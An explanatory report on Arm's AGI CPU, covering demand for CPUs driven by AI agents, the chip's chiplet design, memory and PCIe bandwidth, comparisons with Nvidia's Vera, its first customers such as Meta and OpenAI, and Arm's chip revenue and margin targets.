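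Faster tools could reduce the need for cores too. A test program that skips parts of the software the agent hasn't changed does less work on the CPU. Raj and colleagues mention an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which starting tools before the whole command was ready cut delays by up to 38.8 percent. The CPU still has as much work to do with that method.

In November 2026, researchers were still working out how to measure agents' use of processors. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) describes current language model benchmarks as a poor guide to how agents use CPUs and GPUs together. Its tests used a local machine rather than a data center. None of these experiments measured cores per gigawatt, so they support the direction of Haas's forecast much better than its size.

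### Demand at other companies

Nvidia's plans are evidence from outside Arm that demand for CPUs is growing. Haas told Arm's investors that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said a week earlier that its Vera CPU would be a multibillion-dollar business. Haas said that six months before that, Huang had barely thought of Nvidia as having a CPU business. Nvidia also announced a liquid-cooled rack with 256 CPUs. Like Arm, Nvidia has a CPU to sell, but it makes most of its money from accelerators and had less need to persuade anyone that CPUs matter.

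Customers and analysts also noticed the change. Janardhan said Meta did not want to starve either its CPUs or its GPUs. Mark Lipacis, an analyst at Evercore ISI, told Haas that he had not seen demand grow like this in 25 years covering technology and that many companies seemed unprepared for it.

Haas told Thompson that he worried more about the supply of memory, which every new CPU server needs, than about getting enough processors made. He said Arm could sell more chips if more memory were available. Accelerators also use large amounts of memory, so a data center operator may struggle to buy CPU servers even when processors are available.

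Haas later said that people had found Arm's forecast for the CPU market too optimistic in March but had since changed their minds. According to Digital Today, he explained that demand was growing faster than expected as OpenAI, Anthropic, Salesforce and ServiceNow added agents to their products. Those companies' customers may not run every agent in a data center. Bergey told Arm's investors that running agents on a phone can cost less than paying for tokens in the cloud and can keep private data on the device. Arm would still earn a royalty on the phone's processor, but it would not sell an AGI CPU for that work.

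## How the AGI CPU is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and no CPU provides that by itself. When a journalist asked on launch day whether AGI was more than a name, Haas answered that CPUs would be everywhere and would have "an AI component", and that the name "felt right", according to Arm's transcript. Awad told The Register that the CPU would be "fundamental to ultimately achieving AGI" (Briefly, *Arm rolls its own 136-core AGI CPU to chase AI hype train*). That may be true, since accelerators can't work without CPUs, but the same would be true of a processor from Intel or AMD.

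Some commentators found the name misleading. In *Arm AGI CPU*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, one person called it "bordering on securities fraud" because investors might think Arm had achieved AGI. Another wrote that there was "nothing AI about it". A reader could also easily take "AGI" literally in the headline of Moore-Colyer's Live Science article, *Scientists build specialist 'AGI processor'*.

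Mann (2026), in *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU*, objected to Arm, Nvidia and Amazon marketing CPUs for agents, arguing that agents are a general-purpose workload like any other. The bug fix described earlier supports his argument, because servers searched files and tested software long before agents existed. Some CPUs may still suit this work better than others, depending on how many programs they can run at once and how quickly they can supply those programs with data.

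### Two identical chiplets

Arm published the main specifications in March 2026 and explained the design that August at Hot Chips, a conference on new processors. The AGI CPU consists of two identical chiplets in one package. Each chiplet has 70 Neoverse V3 cores, arranged in 35 tiles of two, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm’s AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Each chiplet also has more than 50 billion transistors.

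Arm uses at most 68 of the 70 cores on each chiplet, so the largest version has 136. In *Arm AGI mit Neoverse V3*, Rißka attributes the two unused cores to manufacturing yield, the share of chips that come out usable. A small flaw can ruin a core, and leaving two unused lets Arm put chiplets with one or two bad cores in its largest processor. It also means Arm has to switch off two good cores on a flawless chiplet.

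At launch, The Next Platform counted 60 regular cores per chiplet in Arm's picture of the chip and couldn't find a way to reach 136. The August presentation resolved the discrepancy. ServeTheHome, reporting live, mentioned 144 physical cores at one point, but that conflicts with its own count of 70 per chiplet.

TSMC makes the chiplets on N3P, one of its 3-nanometer processes. A newer process generally allows smaller transistors that use less power. ServeTheHome reported that Arm chose N3P because it was fast and proven, and inferred that Arm either didn't want to risk the newer N2 process or couldn't get access to it. Awad described the package as standard.

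### What each core can do

A V3 core can decode up to ten instructions in each clock cycle and keep more than 384 in progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. If one instruction has to wait for data, the core can work on later ones that don't depend on it. This helps with jobs such as building the online shop's software, where some steps have to happen in order, so extra cores can't speed them up.

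The 136-core version normally runs at 3.2 GHz, or 3.2 billion cycles per second, and can reach 3.5 GHz. The 3.7 GHz figure in many descriptions applies only to the 64-core version. Arm could have designed the cores for higher speeds, but ServeTheHome reported that the company preferred to save chip area and energy. An operator running thousands of test jobs also cares more about the speed with every core busy than about the maximum speed.

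Each core has two 128-bit vector units, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Each unit can hold eight 16-bit numbers, a common size in AI models. The cores also have instructions for multiplying small tables of numbers, so they can run a small model or compare documents in a search. Electronic Design's *Arm Now Sells Hyperscaler Server Chips* notes that heavy training and inference (running a finished model) will still need separate accelerators.

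Security features are useful because agents often run code that a model has just written. V3 can isolate a program in an encrypted section of memory, SiliconANGLE reported. Arm's product brief also lists pointer authentication, which detects tampering with the memory addresses a program uses, and a feature that restricts where a program can jump. These protections make some attacks harder, but an operator still has to decide which files and accounts each agent can use.

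### One thread per core

Each core runs one thread (a sequence of instructions) at a time. Many Intel and AMD cores can run two at once, which is called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). With SMT, one thread can use the core's circuits while the other waits for data, but the threads also share the core's caches and connection to memory, so each usually runs slower than it would alone.

Awad said SMT suits programs that need little memory bandwidth, but agents have many threads to serve while expensive accelerators wait. He put the ideal bandwidth at 4 to 6 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per process. The AGI CPU has about 6.2 GB/s per core, so two busy threads sharing a core would get only about 3.1 GB/s each. The Next Platform adds that leaving out SMT makes performance more predictable and removes a possible route for attacks.

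Awad's argument is weaker for threads that spend much of their time waiting for memory, because a second thread could use some of that time. Nvidia's Vera, which was also built for agents, has SMT. The Register pointed out that Intel's Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest also run one thread per core, and Awad replied that they differ from Arm's chip in memory bandwidth.

### The 64-, 128- and 136-core versions

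All three versions use the same two chiplets, with different numbers of cores switched on. The clock speeds in the table come from ServeTheHome. The figures per core follow from the specifications.

| | 136 cores | 128 cores | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's description | Maximum core count | Optimized for total cost | Maximum memory per core |
| Normal clock speed | 3.2 GHz | 3.2 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
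| Maximum clock speed | 3.5 GHz | 3.5 GHz | 3.7 GHz |
| Power per core, at 300 watts | 2.2 watts | 2.3 watts | 4.7 watts |
| Peak memory bandwidth per core | 6.2 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s | 13.2 GB/s |
| Shared cache per core | 0.9 MB | 1 MB | 2 MB |

The 128-core version has only 6 percent fewer cores than the largest version. It is probably cheaper to make, because each chiplet can have up to six defective cores instead of two. The 64-core version suits databases and searches that are limited by memory bandwidth rather than by the number of cores. It would be a poor choice for running thousands of small software tests, since it uses about twice as much power per core.

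Arm lists 300 watts for every version, but a note in the product brief describes this as a preset within a configurable range, without giving the range's limits. The configurable range may explain the 420 watts that Awad thought might be a typo. If operators can set the limit that high, the chip could sustain higher speeds under load, but Arm's efficiency figures for 300 watts would no longer apply.

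### Memory bandwidth

The AGI CPU has 12 memory channels, six on each chiplet. A channel is a separate connection to the server's memory modules, so all 12 can carry data at once. With the fastest supported memory, DDR5-8800, each channel makes 8,800 million transfers a second and moves 8 bytes each time:

12 channels × 8,800 million transfers/s × 8 bytes = 844.8 GB/s

That is 6.2 GB/s for each of the 136 cores. Suppose an agent has to search 115 GB of text, the size of the collection in the study by Raj and colleagues. The whole processor could read it in 0.14 seconds at the peak rate, while a single core limited to its equal share would need 18.5 seconds. Real programs rarely reach the peak because some requests have to wait for others.

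In August, Tom's Hardware wrote that DDR5-8800 memory had not yet reached the market. The chip supports that speed only with one module per channel. With two, the memory runs at 6,400 million transfers per second, which provides 614.4 GB/s in total and 4.5 GB/s per core. That bandwidth is still within Awad's ideal range, but 27 percent below the advertised figure.

A customer who wants the maximum 6 TB of memory may have to accept the lower speed. That is 512 GB per channel, which requires either two 256 GB modules or one 512 GB module. Capacity could matter more than speed for running many agents, each with its own copy of a project open.

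Arm calls the AGI CPU's bandwidth per core "class-leading". According to AInauten's *AI Innovators Adopt NVIDIA Vera*, Nvidia lists up to 1.2 TB/s for Vera's 88 cores, or about 13.6 GB/s per core. That is more than twice the bandwidth per core of the 136-core AGI CPU and slightly more than that of the 64-core version. If each Vera core runs two threads, though, each thread gets about 6.8 GB/s, close to what each core gets in the 136-core AGI CPU.

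Because so many cores share the memory, one program could also slow down the others. ServeTheHome reported that the AGI CPU can divide memory resources between programs to prevent this. For example, an operator could stop a large document search from delaying the software that keeps the accelerators supplied.

### Connections to accelerators and storage

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard connection between a processor and devices such as accelerators, network cards and disks. The AGI CPU has 96 lanes of PCIe 6.0, enough for six accelerators with 16 lanes each. An operator can also split each group into four smaller connections, which would allow 24 fast disks. A PCIe 6.0 lane carries about 8 GB/s in each direction, so all 96 can carry up to 768 GB/s into the processor. This is close to the memory bandwidth, and ServeTheHome reported that Arm intended the two to match.

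Awad said Arm chose PCIe 6.0 because it was the fastest standard connection with designs available when work on the chip began. He said Arm was considering NVLink, Nvidia's own connection for its accelerators, for later versions and had already promised it for a future compute subsystem. The current version would connect to Nvidia accelerators through PCIe, whereas Nvidia's own Vera CPU can use NVLink.

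The PCIe lanes also support CXL 3.0, a standard that lets the processor use memory on an expansion device. This helps when the memory modules are full, but the device takes up lanes that could connect an accelerator. Arm's product brief lists only memory devices, known as type 3. Awad told a journalist that the chip also supports types 1 and 2, which include accelerators that can keep up-to-date copies of data from the CPU's memory.

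### Caches and the mesh

Memory is slow compared with a core. Arm says a request to memory takes less than 100 nanoseconds, which is up to 320 cycles at 3.2 GHz. A core that takes in ten instructions per cycle would have 384 in progress after about 40 cycles, and might then have to stop. The chip avoids most of these waits by keeping recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores.

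A core first checks its own caches, which hold 64 KB of data at the first level and 2 MB at the second (L2). If the data isn't there, the request goes out over the mesh, an 8-by-9 grid of connections that joins the cores to memory and other devices. A home node in the mesh then checks the shared system-level cache and a record of which cores have copies of the data. If neither the shared cache nor another core supplies the data, the request continues to memory.

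Arm's product brief lists 128 MB of shared system-level cache for all three versions of the processor, probably 64 MB in each of the two chiplets. ServerNews' *До 136 ядер, 96 линий PCIe 6.0 и 12 каналов DDR5-8800* (2026) also lists 128 MB in total, separate from the 128 to 272 MB of L2 cache, which depends on the number of cores. Tom's Hardware instead reports up to 272 MB of system-level cache, but also describes a 128 MB cache in each chiplet's mesh, which would make 256 MB. The 272 MB is almost certainly the total for the private L2 caches, since 136 cores with 2 MB each add up to that amount.

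Each of the 136 cores has 2 MB of cache to itself, for a total of 272 MB, so a large search can't use all of that when most cores are idle. The cores share another 128 MB. Rißka notes that other parts of the chip also use the shared cache, so the cores don't always get all of it.

### The link between the chiplets

Cores often request data from memory attached to the other chiplet. These requests cross a link built to UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets. Tom's Hardware reports that the link has 16 blocks of 16 lanes, with each lane running at 32 billion transfers per second. At one bit per transfer, each block carries 64 GB/s in each direction, so all 16 carry about 1 TB/s each way. This matches the 2 TB/s that Arm advertises for both directions combined. ServeTheHome mentions only two blocks, but those would carry just 128 GB/s each way, so Tom's Hardware's count must be right.

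Each chiplet's memory can supply at most 422 GB/s, so even if every core read only from the other chiplet's memory, the data would use less than half the capacity of the link between the chiplets.

Crossing the link still takes time. Software can treat the memory as two regions, which lets it keep a program's data near the cores that use it, or as a single region, which is easier to program for. If data is spread evenly across a single region, half of the requests have to cross the link. The Next Platform reported in March that any core could reach any of the processor's memory in under 100 nanoseconds. ServeTheHome associated the low delays with the two-region setting, so it is unclear whether the 100-nanosecond figure also covers requests that cross the link.

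### Cores and input/output on the same chiplet

Arm differs from its rivals mainly in putting the cores, memory controllers and PCIe connections on the same chiplet. AMD, Intel and now Nvidia separate computing from input and output (I/O). In AMD's server processors, for example, the cores are on one set of chiplets and the memory controllers on another, so every request to memory has to leave the chiplet it came from. In the AGI CPU, a request has to leave its chiplet only when the data is in the other half of the memory.

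Awad said this was better than separate I/O chiplets because it gives the processor fewer memory regions and shorter delays. Tom's Hardware agrees that it could help programs that are sensitive to delay, including some agent workloads. It also meant that Arm had only one chiplet design to develop and test, which probably saved time on its first server processor.

The drawback is less room for cores. The Next Platform puts the practical limit for one piece of silicon at a little over 800 square millimeters. Memory controllers and PCIe circuits take up part of that area, and they don't shrink as much as cores do on a newer process. A company that moves them to a separate I/O chiplet can make that chiplet on an older, cheaper process and use the advanced one for the cores. Tom's Hardware says Arm's rivals use separate chiplets to fit more computing power into a processor.

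Arm's design is also less flexible. Each chiplet has 70 cores, six memory channels and 48 PCIe lanes, whether or not the customer needs all of them. To make the 64-core version, Arm has to use two full chiplets and switch off 76 of their 140 cores. With separate I/O, Arm could have used fewer compute chiplets while keeping the same memory and PCIe connections.

### An older core in a new chip

The V3 core was two and a half years old when Arm presented the AGI CPU at Hot Chips. Rißka wrote that the chip makes surprisingly many compromises and probably won't be a big success. He expected the large companies' own Arm chips to keep gaining ground. He compared the AGI CPU mainly with Vera, although he acknowledged that the two have different customers.

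| | AGI CPU, largest version | Nvidia Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 136 | 88 |
| SMT | No | Yes |
| First-level data cache per core | 64 KB | 96 KB |
| L2 cache per core | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared cache | 128 MB | 164 MB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 845 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| PCIe lanes | 96 | 16 |

Vera has fewer cores but more shared cache and memory bandwidth. The AGI CPU has six times as many PCIe lanes and uses ordinary server memory modules, which makes it a more natural replacement for an Intel or AMD processor. A customer with accelerators from several companies would need those lanes more than one who buys Nvidia's complete system.

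Rißka also criticized the lack of SME2, an extension of Arm's instruction set that speeds up the arithmetic of AI models on the CPU. Newer phone chips already have it. The omission matters little in a head node, because the accelerators do the same arithmetic much faster, but it matters more to a company that wants to run small models on a rack of CPUs. Vera uses the same generation of the instruction set, Armv9.2, so Arm's choice was not unusual for a 2026 server chip.

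The Next Platform reported that Arm chose the V3 core and its compute subsystem to get the Meta project going quickly. Haas told Thompson that Meta wanted a fast chip on the schedule it needed, and that the first one to come back from the factory worked. He wasn't surprised, because Arm had already tested the subsystem. A newer core would have made the chip more competitive, but Meta would probably have had to wait longer for it.

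An established core also helps with software. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has 132 V3 cores, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm AGI CPU Launched*. Awad said programs tuned for one cloud company's Neoverse processor also run well on other cloud companies' Neoverse processors and on the AGI CPU. Meta did much of its early software work on rented Arm servers before the AGI CPU was ready.

Arm's *Hot Chips 2026*, by contrast, says Arm started from what agents need instead of adapting a conventional server processor. Agents need fast cores to run code, memory bandwidth to search for information, and fast connections to networks and storage for tool calls. The chip provides all three, but Arm had released the V3 subsystem in February 2024, and Haas said customers had wanted a chip before demand from agents took off. The changes Arm made to the subsystem are better evidence for its account. Each chiplet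 went from 64 cores to 70 and from PCIe 5.0 to PCIe 6.0. Even so, The Next Platform thinks Arm chose the faster connections because Meta needed them.

### Later versions

Arm told customers from the start that there would be more than one AGI CPU, and Awad wrote in March that follow-on products were "committed". At the press session, a Reuters journalist mentioned a 2027 chip on Arm's roadmap, but Awad declined to discuss it. The Next Platform wrote that the roadmap implied, but did not guarantee, a new chip every year. At that pace, the second generation would arrive in 2027 and the third in 2028.

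This schedule would be demanding because a server processor usually takes more than a year to develop and Arm would have to work on several at once. The Next Platform suspects that SoftBank bought Ampere partly to give Arm a second design team. SoftBank had not said how it would combine the two companies' work.

The Next Platform also speculated that a later AGI CPU could have four chiplets made on a 2-nanometer process, with about six times as many transistors. The sixfold estimate seems too high because it relies on High NA lithography machines, which can print only half as large an area at a time as current machines. Four of those smaller chiplets would have about the same total area as today's two, so the increase would be closer to threefold.

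Using four chiplets would also make it harder to keep the cores and I/O on the same chiplet. Each chiplet now uses one edge to link to its partner, leaving three for memory and PCIe. In a square of four, each would need links on two edges, leaving only two for memory and PCIe. Arm might then have to accept fewer outside connections per chiplet or move some of them to separate chiplets, as its rivals do.

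In September 2026 Arm announced a new compute subsystem, Neoverse CSS N4, which supports up to 128 cores on one die, LPDDR6 memory and PCIe 7.0 (Patrizio, 2026, *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*). Arm says N4 has up to twice the performance of its predecessor, N3, and 1.25 times the performance per watt. If both figures apply to the same configuration, N4 would use 1.6 times as much power as N3.

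Arm presented N4 on 8 September, the date of GamesBeat's report, and promoted the existing AGI CPU at the same event. N4 lets licensees start designing chips with newer memory and PCIe connections than the AGI CPU has.

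## Meta, OpenAI and the other first customers

Arm named nine customers for the AGI CPU at the launch: Meta, OpenAI, Cerebras, Cloudflare, F5, Positron, Rebellions, SAP and SK Telecom. Neither Arm nor the customers said how many chips each would buy, at what price or by what date. Arm wrote in its press release that customers "will deploy" the chip, but four of the eight customer statements in Awad's launch post were more cautious.

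| Customer | Planned use | What the customer said at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agents, general servers, work alongside MTIA accelerators | It helped develop the chip in order to deploy it |
| OpenAI | Mainly head nodes | The chip "will play an important role in our infrastructure" |
| Rebellions | Head nodes | It is delivering servers that combine the chip with its accelerators |
| SK Telecom | AI data centers with Rebellions accelerators | Its new AI infrastructure includes the chip |
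| Positron | Head nodes | It sees "a powerful opportunity" in combining the chip with its accelerators |
| Cerebras | Head nodes | Arm's move is "a positive step" |
| Cloudflare | Agents and general servers | The chip offers fast, energy-efficient computing |
| SAP | Databases in its own data centers | The chip extends what SAP has done with Graviton |
| F5 | Networking and security appliances | No statement in the post |

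Only the first four wrote as if they had decided to use the chip. The others offered vague praise, which is common for a partner's launch, so they may have ordered it too.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta (2026) announced that it would develop "multiple generations" of CPUs with Arm for AI and general-purpose computing. This commits Meta to joint design work but not to any published number of chips. Awad told Arm's investors that Meta and some other customers had committed to the first two generations, and that Arm was still defining the third with customers. He did not say whether committing to the second generation meant ordering chips or only agreeing to help specify them.

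At the press session, a CNBC journalist asked how much the Meta deal was worth, how many chips it covered and how many years it would last. According to Arm's transcript, Haas deferred all financial questions to the investor session. At that session, he and his colleagues took several questions about customers but gave no figure for Meta.

Meta plans to use the chip for its family of apps and alongside MTIA, its own accelerator. It intends to deploy four new generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). Those accelerators will need CPUs, so Arm could sell more chips as Meta installs more MTIA. Arm's chip might be a head node in the same server as the accelerators or run in a separate rack nearby. Haas said in March that Janardhan had talked about head nodes, but in July, in Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings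 Call* (2026), he listed Meta under agents and general-purpose servers, so Meta may well want both arrangements.

Meta also promised to publish its board and rack designs for the chip later in 2026 through the Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share designs for data center hardware. Other buyers could then order the same servers, which would give manufacturers a reason to make more of them.

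Meta's agreement covers several generations of Arm's chips, but Haas told investors that he expected a replacement cycle of about five years. Arm will release new versions more often than that. Awad thought the cycle might change, because it depends on capital costs and depreciation, and the sums involved are now so large. If Meta installs first-generation chips in 2027 and keeps them for five years, it will buy the second generation mainly for new data centers or to replace other companies' processors.

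### Why moving to Arm doesn't tie Meta to the AGI CPU

Haas told investors that Meta's project to move its software to Arm had gone from "can we do this" to "yes, let's do this" because, as he recalled Saab's words, the power savings were too large to ignore. Arm had worked with Meta on software for years, according to Arm's investor presentation. Speakers at the launch said that language models now often help with this kind of conversion, according to Arm's keynote summary.

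Meta's software is no longer an obstacle to buying the AGI CPU or a competing Arm-based processor. A customer that has moved its code from x86 to Arm's architecture can switch between processors from Arm, Nvidia and Amazon with little extra work, and Meta uses all three.

### Meta's other CPUs

Meta is putting Nvidia's Grace CPUs into its data centers as standalone servers, without Nvidia accelerators. The companies call this the first large-scale deployment of its kind, Tom's Hardware reported. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center business, said Meta was getting up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads. He said Meta's tests of the newer Vera were "very promising". The companies said large deployments of Vera alone could start in 2027. Arm expects to begin selling the AGI CPU in quantity that year.

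Buck was promoting his own product, and "up to" may describe only the best case. But if Grace now meets Meta's targets for both performance and power on some work, the gap in the market that led Meta to Arm has narrowed.

On 24 April 2026, a month after Arm's launch, Meta agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores from Amazon, with an option to add more. The deal made Meta one of the largest Graviton customers in the world, according to Amazon's *The deal helps power the agentic workloads behind Meta’s AI efforts*. The agreement covers at least three years, Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC. Bloomberg put its value in the billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS inks multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026). Amazon's figure is for cores, although Quartz describes the deal as tens of millions of processors. Twenty million cores would be about 104,000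 of the 192-core Graviton5.

Meta is buying access to Graviton processors in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon has to find the memory, power and buildings for them, which is an advantage for Meta when all three are scarce. Amazon says Graviton5 suits jobs such as code generation, search and coordinating tasks with many steps. Arm recommends the AGI CPU for much the same work.

Network World's *Meta's compute grab continues* (2026) also lists AMD as a Meta supplier. AMD sells both x86 CPUs and accelerators, so the listing does not show how many CPUs Meta buys from it.

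By July, Arm had secured manufacturing capacity for $1 billion of AGI CPUs through March 2028. Henry said Arm's price was probably not far from the roughly $2,000 of comparable x86 chips. At that price, $1 billion would be about 500,000 chips, with at most 68 million cores in total. Meta's Graviton agreement covers tens of millions of cores, which may be as many as Arm had secured capacity to make for all its customers.

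Janardhan also described clusters that Meta expects to reach five gigawatts, according to AEI's *Arm Launches AGI CPU*. At Haas's estimate of 120 million cores per gigawatt, those clusters would need 600 million cores. Even if Meta bought every chip, Arm's 68 million cores would cover 11 percent of that need, or 45 percent at the older figure of 30 million cores per gigawatt. Meta could become a very large customer for Arm and still get most of its CPUs elsewhere. Arm also earns royalties when Meta uses Graviton or Grace.

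### OpenAI's role

OpenAI's plans are less clear. Sachin Katti, its head of industrial compute, wrote that the AGI CPU would strengthen "the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads". That could mean head nodes or separate racks of CPUs. Haas said in July that OpenAI was largely interested in head nodes.

Kevin Weil spoke for OpenAI at the launch, according to AllMind AI's summary. Webex's *Discovery & AI* lists him as vice president of OpenAI for Science. He said that CPUs are critical for coordinating agents and that scientific discovery needs efficient computing.

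OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the chips it would buy or where it would install them. According to ITPro's *Arm's new CPU represents a major shift for the AI data center*, it was unclear whether the chip would have a role in Stargate UK, OpenAI's project with the data center operator Nscale. When the CNBC journalist asked about a deal with OpenAI that "we might see coming", Haas called the company an amazing partner but did not say whether OpenAI had already signed one.

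OpenAI also uses Nvidia's Vera, as Awad acknowledged in June in *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem*. Nvidia designed Vera to feed data to its Rubin accelerators, so OpenAI has little reason to put an AGI CPU in servers with Rubin accelerators. The AGI CPU makes more sense in servers with other companies' accelerators, or in racks that run agents' tools. How many AGI CPUs OpenAI needs will depend partly on how much of its computing moves away from Nvidia.

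This could change if a later version has NVLink. Haas pointed out in July that Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies' Arm CPUs connect to Rubin, though he had nothing to announce.

OpenAI is also SoftBank's partner in Stargate, which may give it a reason to support Arm's launch apart from the chip's quality. There is no evidence that the partnership decided OpenAI's support, but its interest is a weaker sign of independent demand than Cloudflare's.

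### Head nodes for companies without a CPU

Sur, the J.P. Morgan analyst, asked at the investor session which customers were left for Arm. He counted seven other companies with Arm-based processors: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple, which design their own, and Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which were offering or preparing CPUs for sale. He argued that these seven could already cover the whole market Haas had described. Haas replied that the market was growing and that the AGI CPU would fit uses such as head nodes for Cerebras and networking for F5 or Cloudflare.

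Cerebras builds accelerators for running large models quickly. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, wrote that these systems also need efficient CPUs to coordinate data movement and networking. Nvidia can sell its own CPUs with its accelerators, but Cerebras has to get them from another company. Awad told Arm's investors that many accelerator makers also license connection technology from Arm, so Arm can improve the link between CPU and accelerator from both ends.

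Rebellions and Positron have the same need. At the launch, Rebellions showed a server with an AGI CPU and several of its own accelerators. The South Korean carrier SK Telecom plans to use the combination to run its own A.X model and sell AI computing. Positron's accelerators use ordinary memory instead of the specialized kind.

These companies have a use for the chip, but they may not need many chips each. One AGI CPU has enough PCIe lanes for six accelerators at full width, so a company that sells 60,000 accelerators a year could manage with 10,000 CPUs, worth about $20 million at $2,000 each. Arm would need 50 such customers to reach $1 billion in annual sales.

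### SAP, Cloudflare and F5

SAP, the German business software company, has moved its HANA database to Graviton in Amazon's cloud. It also runs its own data centers, partly because some European customers have rules about where their data can be stored. SAP can't buy Graviton chips for those data centers, and Awad said it wanted the same benefits there. The AGI CPU lets SAP run the Arm version of HANA in both places. Haas argued that this could help Amazon too, since SAP could send work to the cloud when its own servers were full.

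Awad said that well over 10,000 companies use Neoverse in the cloud and called all of them potential customers. That is far too broad, because many companies rent servers to avoid running a data center and have no reason to buy a processor. Awad also told investors that Arm was "not going to every mom-and-pop shop", because each customer needs support. SAP has both suitable software and its own data centers, but probably far fewer than 10,000 companies do.

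Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, would like Arm's lower running costs but is too small to design a chip, Awad said. Suppose turning a compute subsystem into a finished processor would cost $200 million. The design alone would cost $4,000 per chip for a company that needs 50,000 chips, twice the price of a comparable processor, but only $100 per chip for a hyperscaler that needs two million. The AGI CPU lets companies like Cloudflare share the design cost with Meta and Arm's other customers.

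F5 sells appliances, ready-made boxes for managing and securing network traffic. According to Awad, companies like F5 often use Arm chips in their cheaper models to save power, but could not buy a fast enough Arm processor for the expensive ones. They therefore have to maintain two versions of their software. With the AGI CPU in its expensive models, F5 could maintain a single Arm version. The number of chips it buys will depend on how well those models sell.

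### How firm the orders are

Haas told investors that the customers whose logos Arm had shown "weren't evaluators". He said all of them were customers "we are going to have backlog from", meaning orders not yet delivered. His use of the future tense suggests that some had not yet ordered.

David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, asked about minimum purchases and fixed prices. Haas expressed only confidence in the forecast, saying that Child would not have allowed numbers he doubted, so it is unclear what happens if a customer changes its mind.

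There are better reasons to think some of the orders were firm. Child had said in November 2025 that Arm would announce a chip only after it had orders that customers could not cancel. If Arm kept to this, it had some by March. Eric Hayes, Arm's head of operations, said Arm's suppliers had talked directly to the customers and were confident in Arm's plans. A supplier that sets aside capacity for a new chipmaker risks its own money, so it would want to know whether the buyers were serious.

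Arm had apparently not settled all the terms, including some prices, by the July call. Child said Arm was still "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms", and Arm was also working out how much of its suppliers' price increases to pass on to customers. Haas said Arm had delivered initial product to multiple customers, but Child said on the same call that shipping would start at the end of the year, so the early deliveries were probably for testing and preparation.

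Arm also has not said how evenly the orders are spread. Lipacis, the Evercore analyst, asked whether five big customers might account for 60 percent of sales, and Haas said only that the customer base would be very diverse. The nine customers are in different industries, but if Meta buys most of the chips, Arm's chip revenue will still depend mainly on Meta.

### New customers, including in China

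By June 2026 Arm had added the cloud company Verda to its list and announced that Oracle's cloud division was joining the AGI CPU "ecosystem". Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president there, said Oracle was "excited to explore" how the chip could help with agents and that it had "the potential" to make AI systems more efficient. His wording suggests an evaluation more than an order, although Haas mentioned Oracle in July when he described the chip's customers.

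Oracle could matter beyond its own use of the chip. If it rents out servers with the AGI CPU, companies too small for Arm to support directly could use the chip by the hour. However, Oracle, like OpenAI, is one of SoftBank's partners in Stargate.

Arm had no Chinese customers to announce in March. Haas told investors that the chip would suit Chinese buyers for the same reasons as anyone else. Asked about export controls, which restrict sales of some advanced chips to China, he said that as far as Arm understood the rules, the AGI CPU would not violate them, and that Arm would comply if they changed. He did not mention a government decision that confirmed Arm's reading.

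In July he said that Arm had added multiple customers "in the US and China", without naming them or saying how many were Chinese. New export restrictions could block the Chinese orders. In the short term Arm would probably lose little revenue, because by July customers wanted about twice as many chips as it had secured the capacity to make, and it could sell the Chinese share to others. The loss would matter more once supply catches up with demand.

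## The five-year revenue targets and the jump in Arm's share price

After the launch event, Child told investors that Arm expected its chips to bring in about $15 billion a year by FY2031, three times the whole company's revenue in FY2026. Arm's shares rose 16.4 percent the next day. The chips would have much lower margins than Arm was used to. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 98 percent in the latest quarter, according to King, in *Arm to sell its own chips, eyeing sales goal of US$15 bil*. Child expected a gross margin of at least 50 percent on the chips by FY2031.

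### Profit on a $1,000 chip

Child argued that Arm would earn more from a lower percentage of a much larger sum. In his example of a $1,000 chip, Arm receives a royalty of $50 for core designs or $100 for a compute subsystem, all of it gross profit. If Arm sells the chip itself, it collects the full $1,000, spends about $500 on manufacturing and keeps about $500 as gross profit. Arm notes in its slides that the $1,000 is an illustration, not the price of the AGI CPU.

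The first generation will earn a lower margin than that. In July Arm told analysts to expect a gross margin in the high 30s, or perhaps the low 40s, which the table shows as 38 and 42 percent.

| What Arm sells | Arm's revenue | Arm's gross profit | Compared with a core licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core designs | $50 | $50 | 1 |
| Compute subsystem | $100 | $100 | 2 times |
| Finished chip, 38% margin | $1,000 | $380 | 7.6 times |
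| Finished chip, 42% margin | $1,000 | $420 | 8.4 times |
| Finished chip, 50% margin | $1,000 | $500 | 10 times |

Even at a 38 percent margin, Arm would earn almost four times as much from a chip as from a subsystem. The margin starts low partly because an outside chip-design company did some of the work. Arm expects to take over that work and reach 50 percent in a couple of years. StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, which includes a summary of the May earnings call, gives the first generation's margin only as "30%+". At exactly 30 percent, the profit would be $300 per chip.

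Engineering and other operating costs hardly change the comparison. At the operating margins Arm forecasts for FY2031, it would make an operating profit of about $300 on the $1,000 chip if it sold the chip itself, and about $65 if a licensee built it from an Arm subsystem.

Unsold stock is a bigger risk for Arm when it sells its own chips than when it licenses designs. At a 40 percent margin, a chip priced at $1,000 would cost Arm $600, so each unsold chip would wipe out the profit from one and a half sales. When a licensee is left with unsold chips, Arm only misses out on the royalty.

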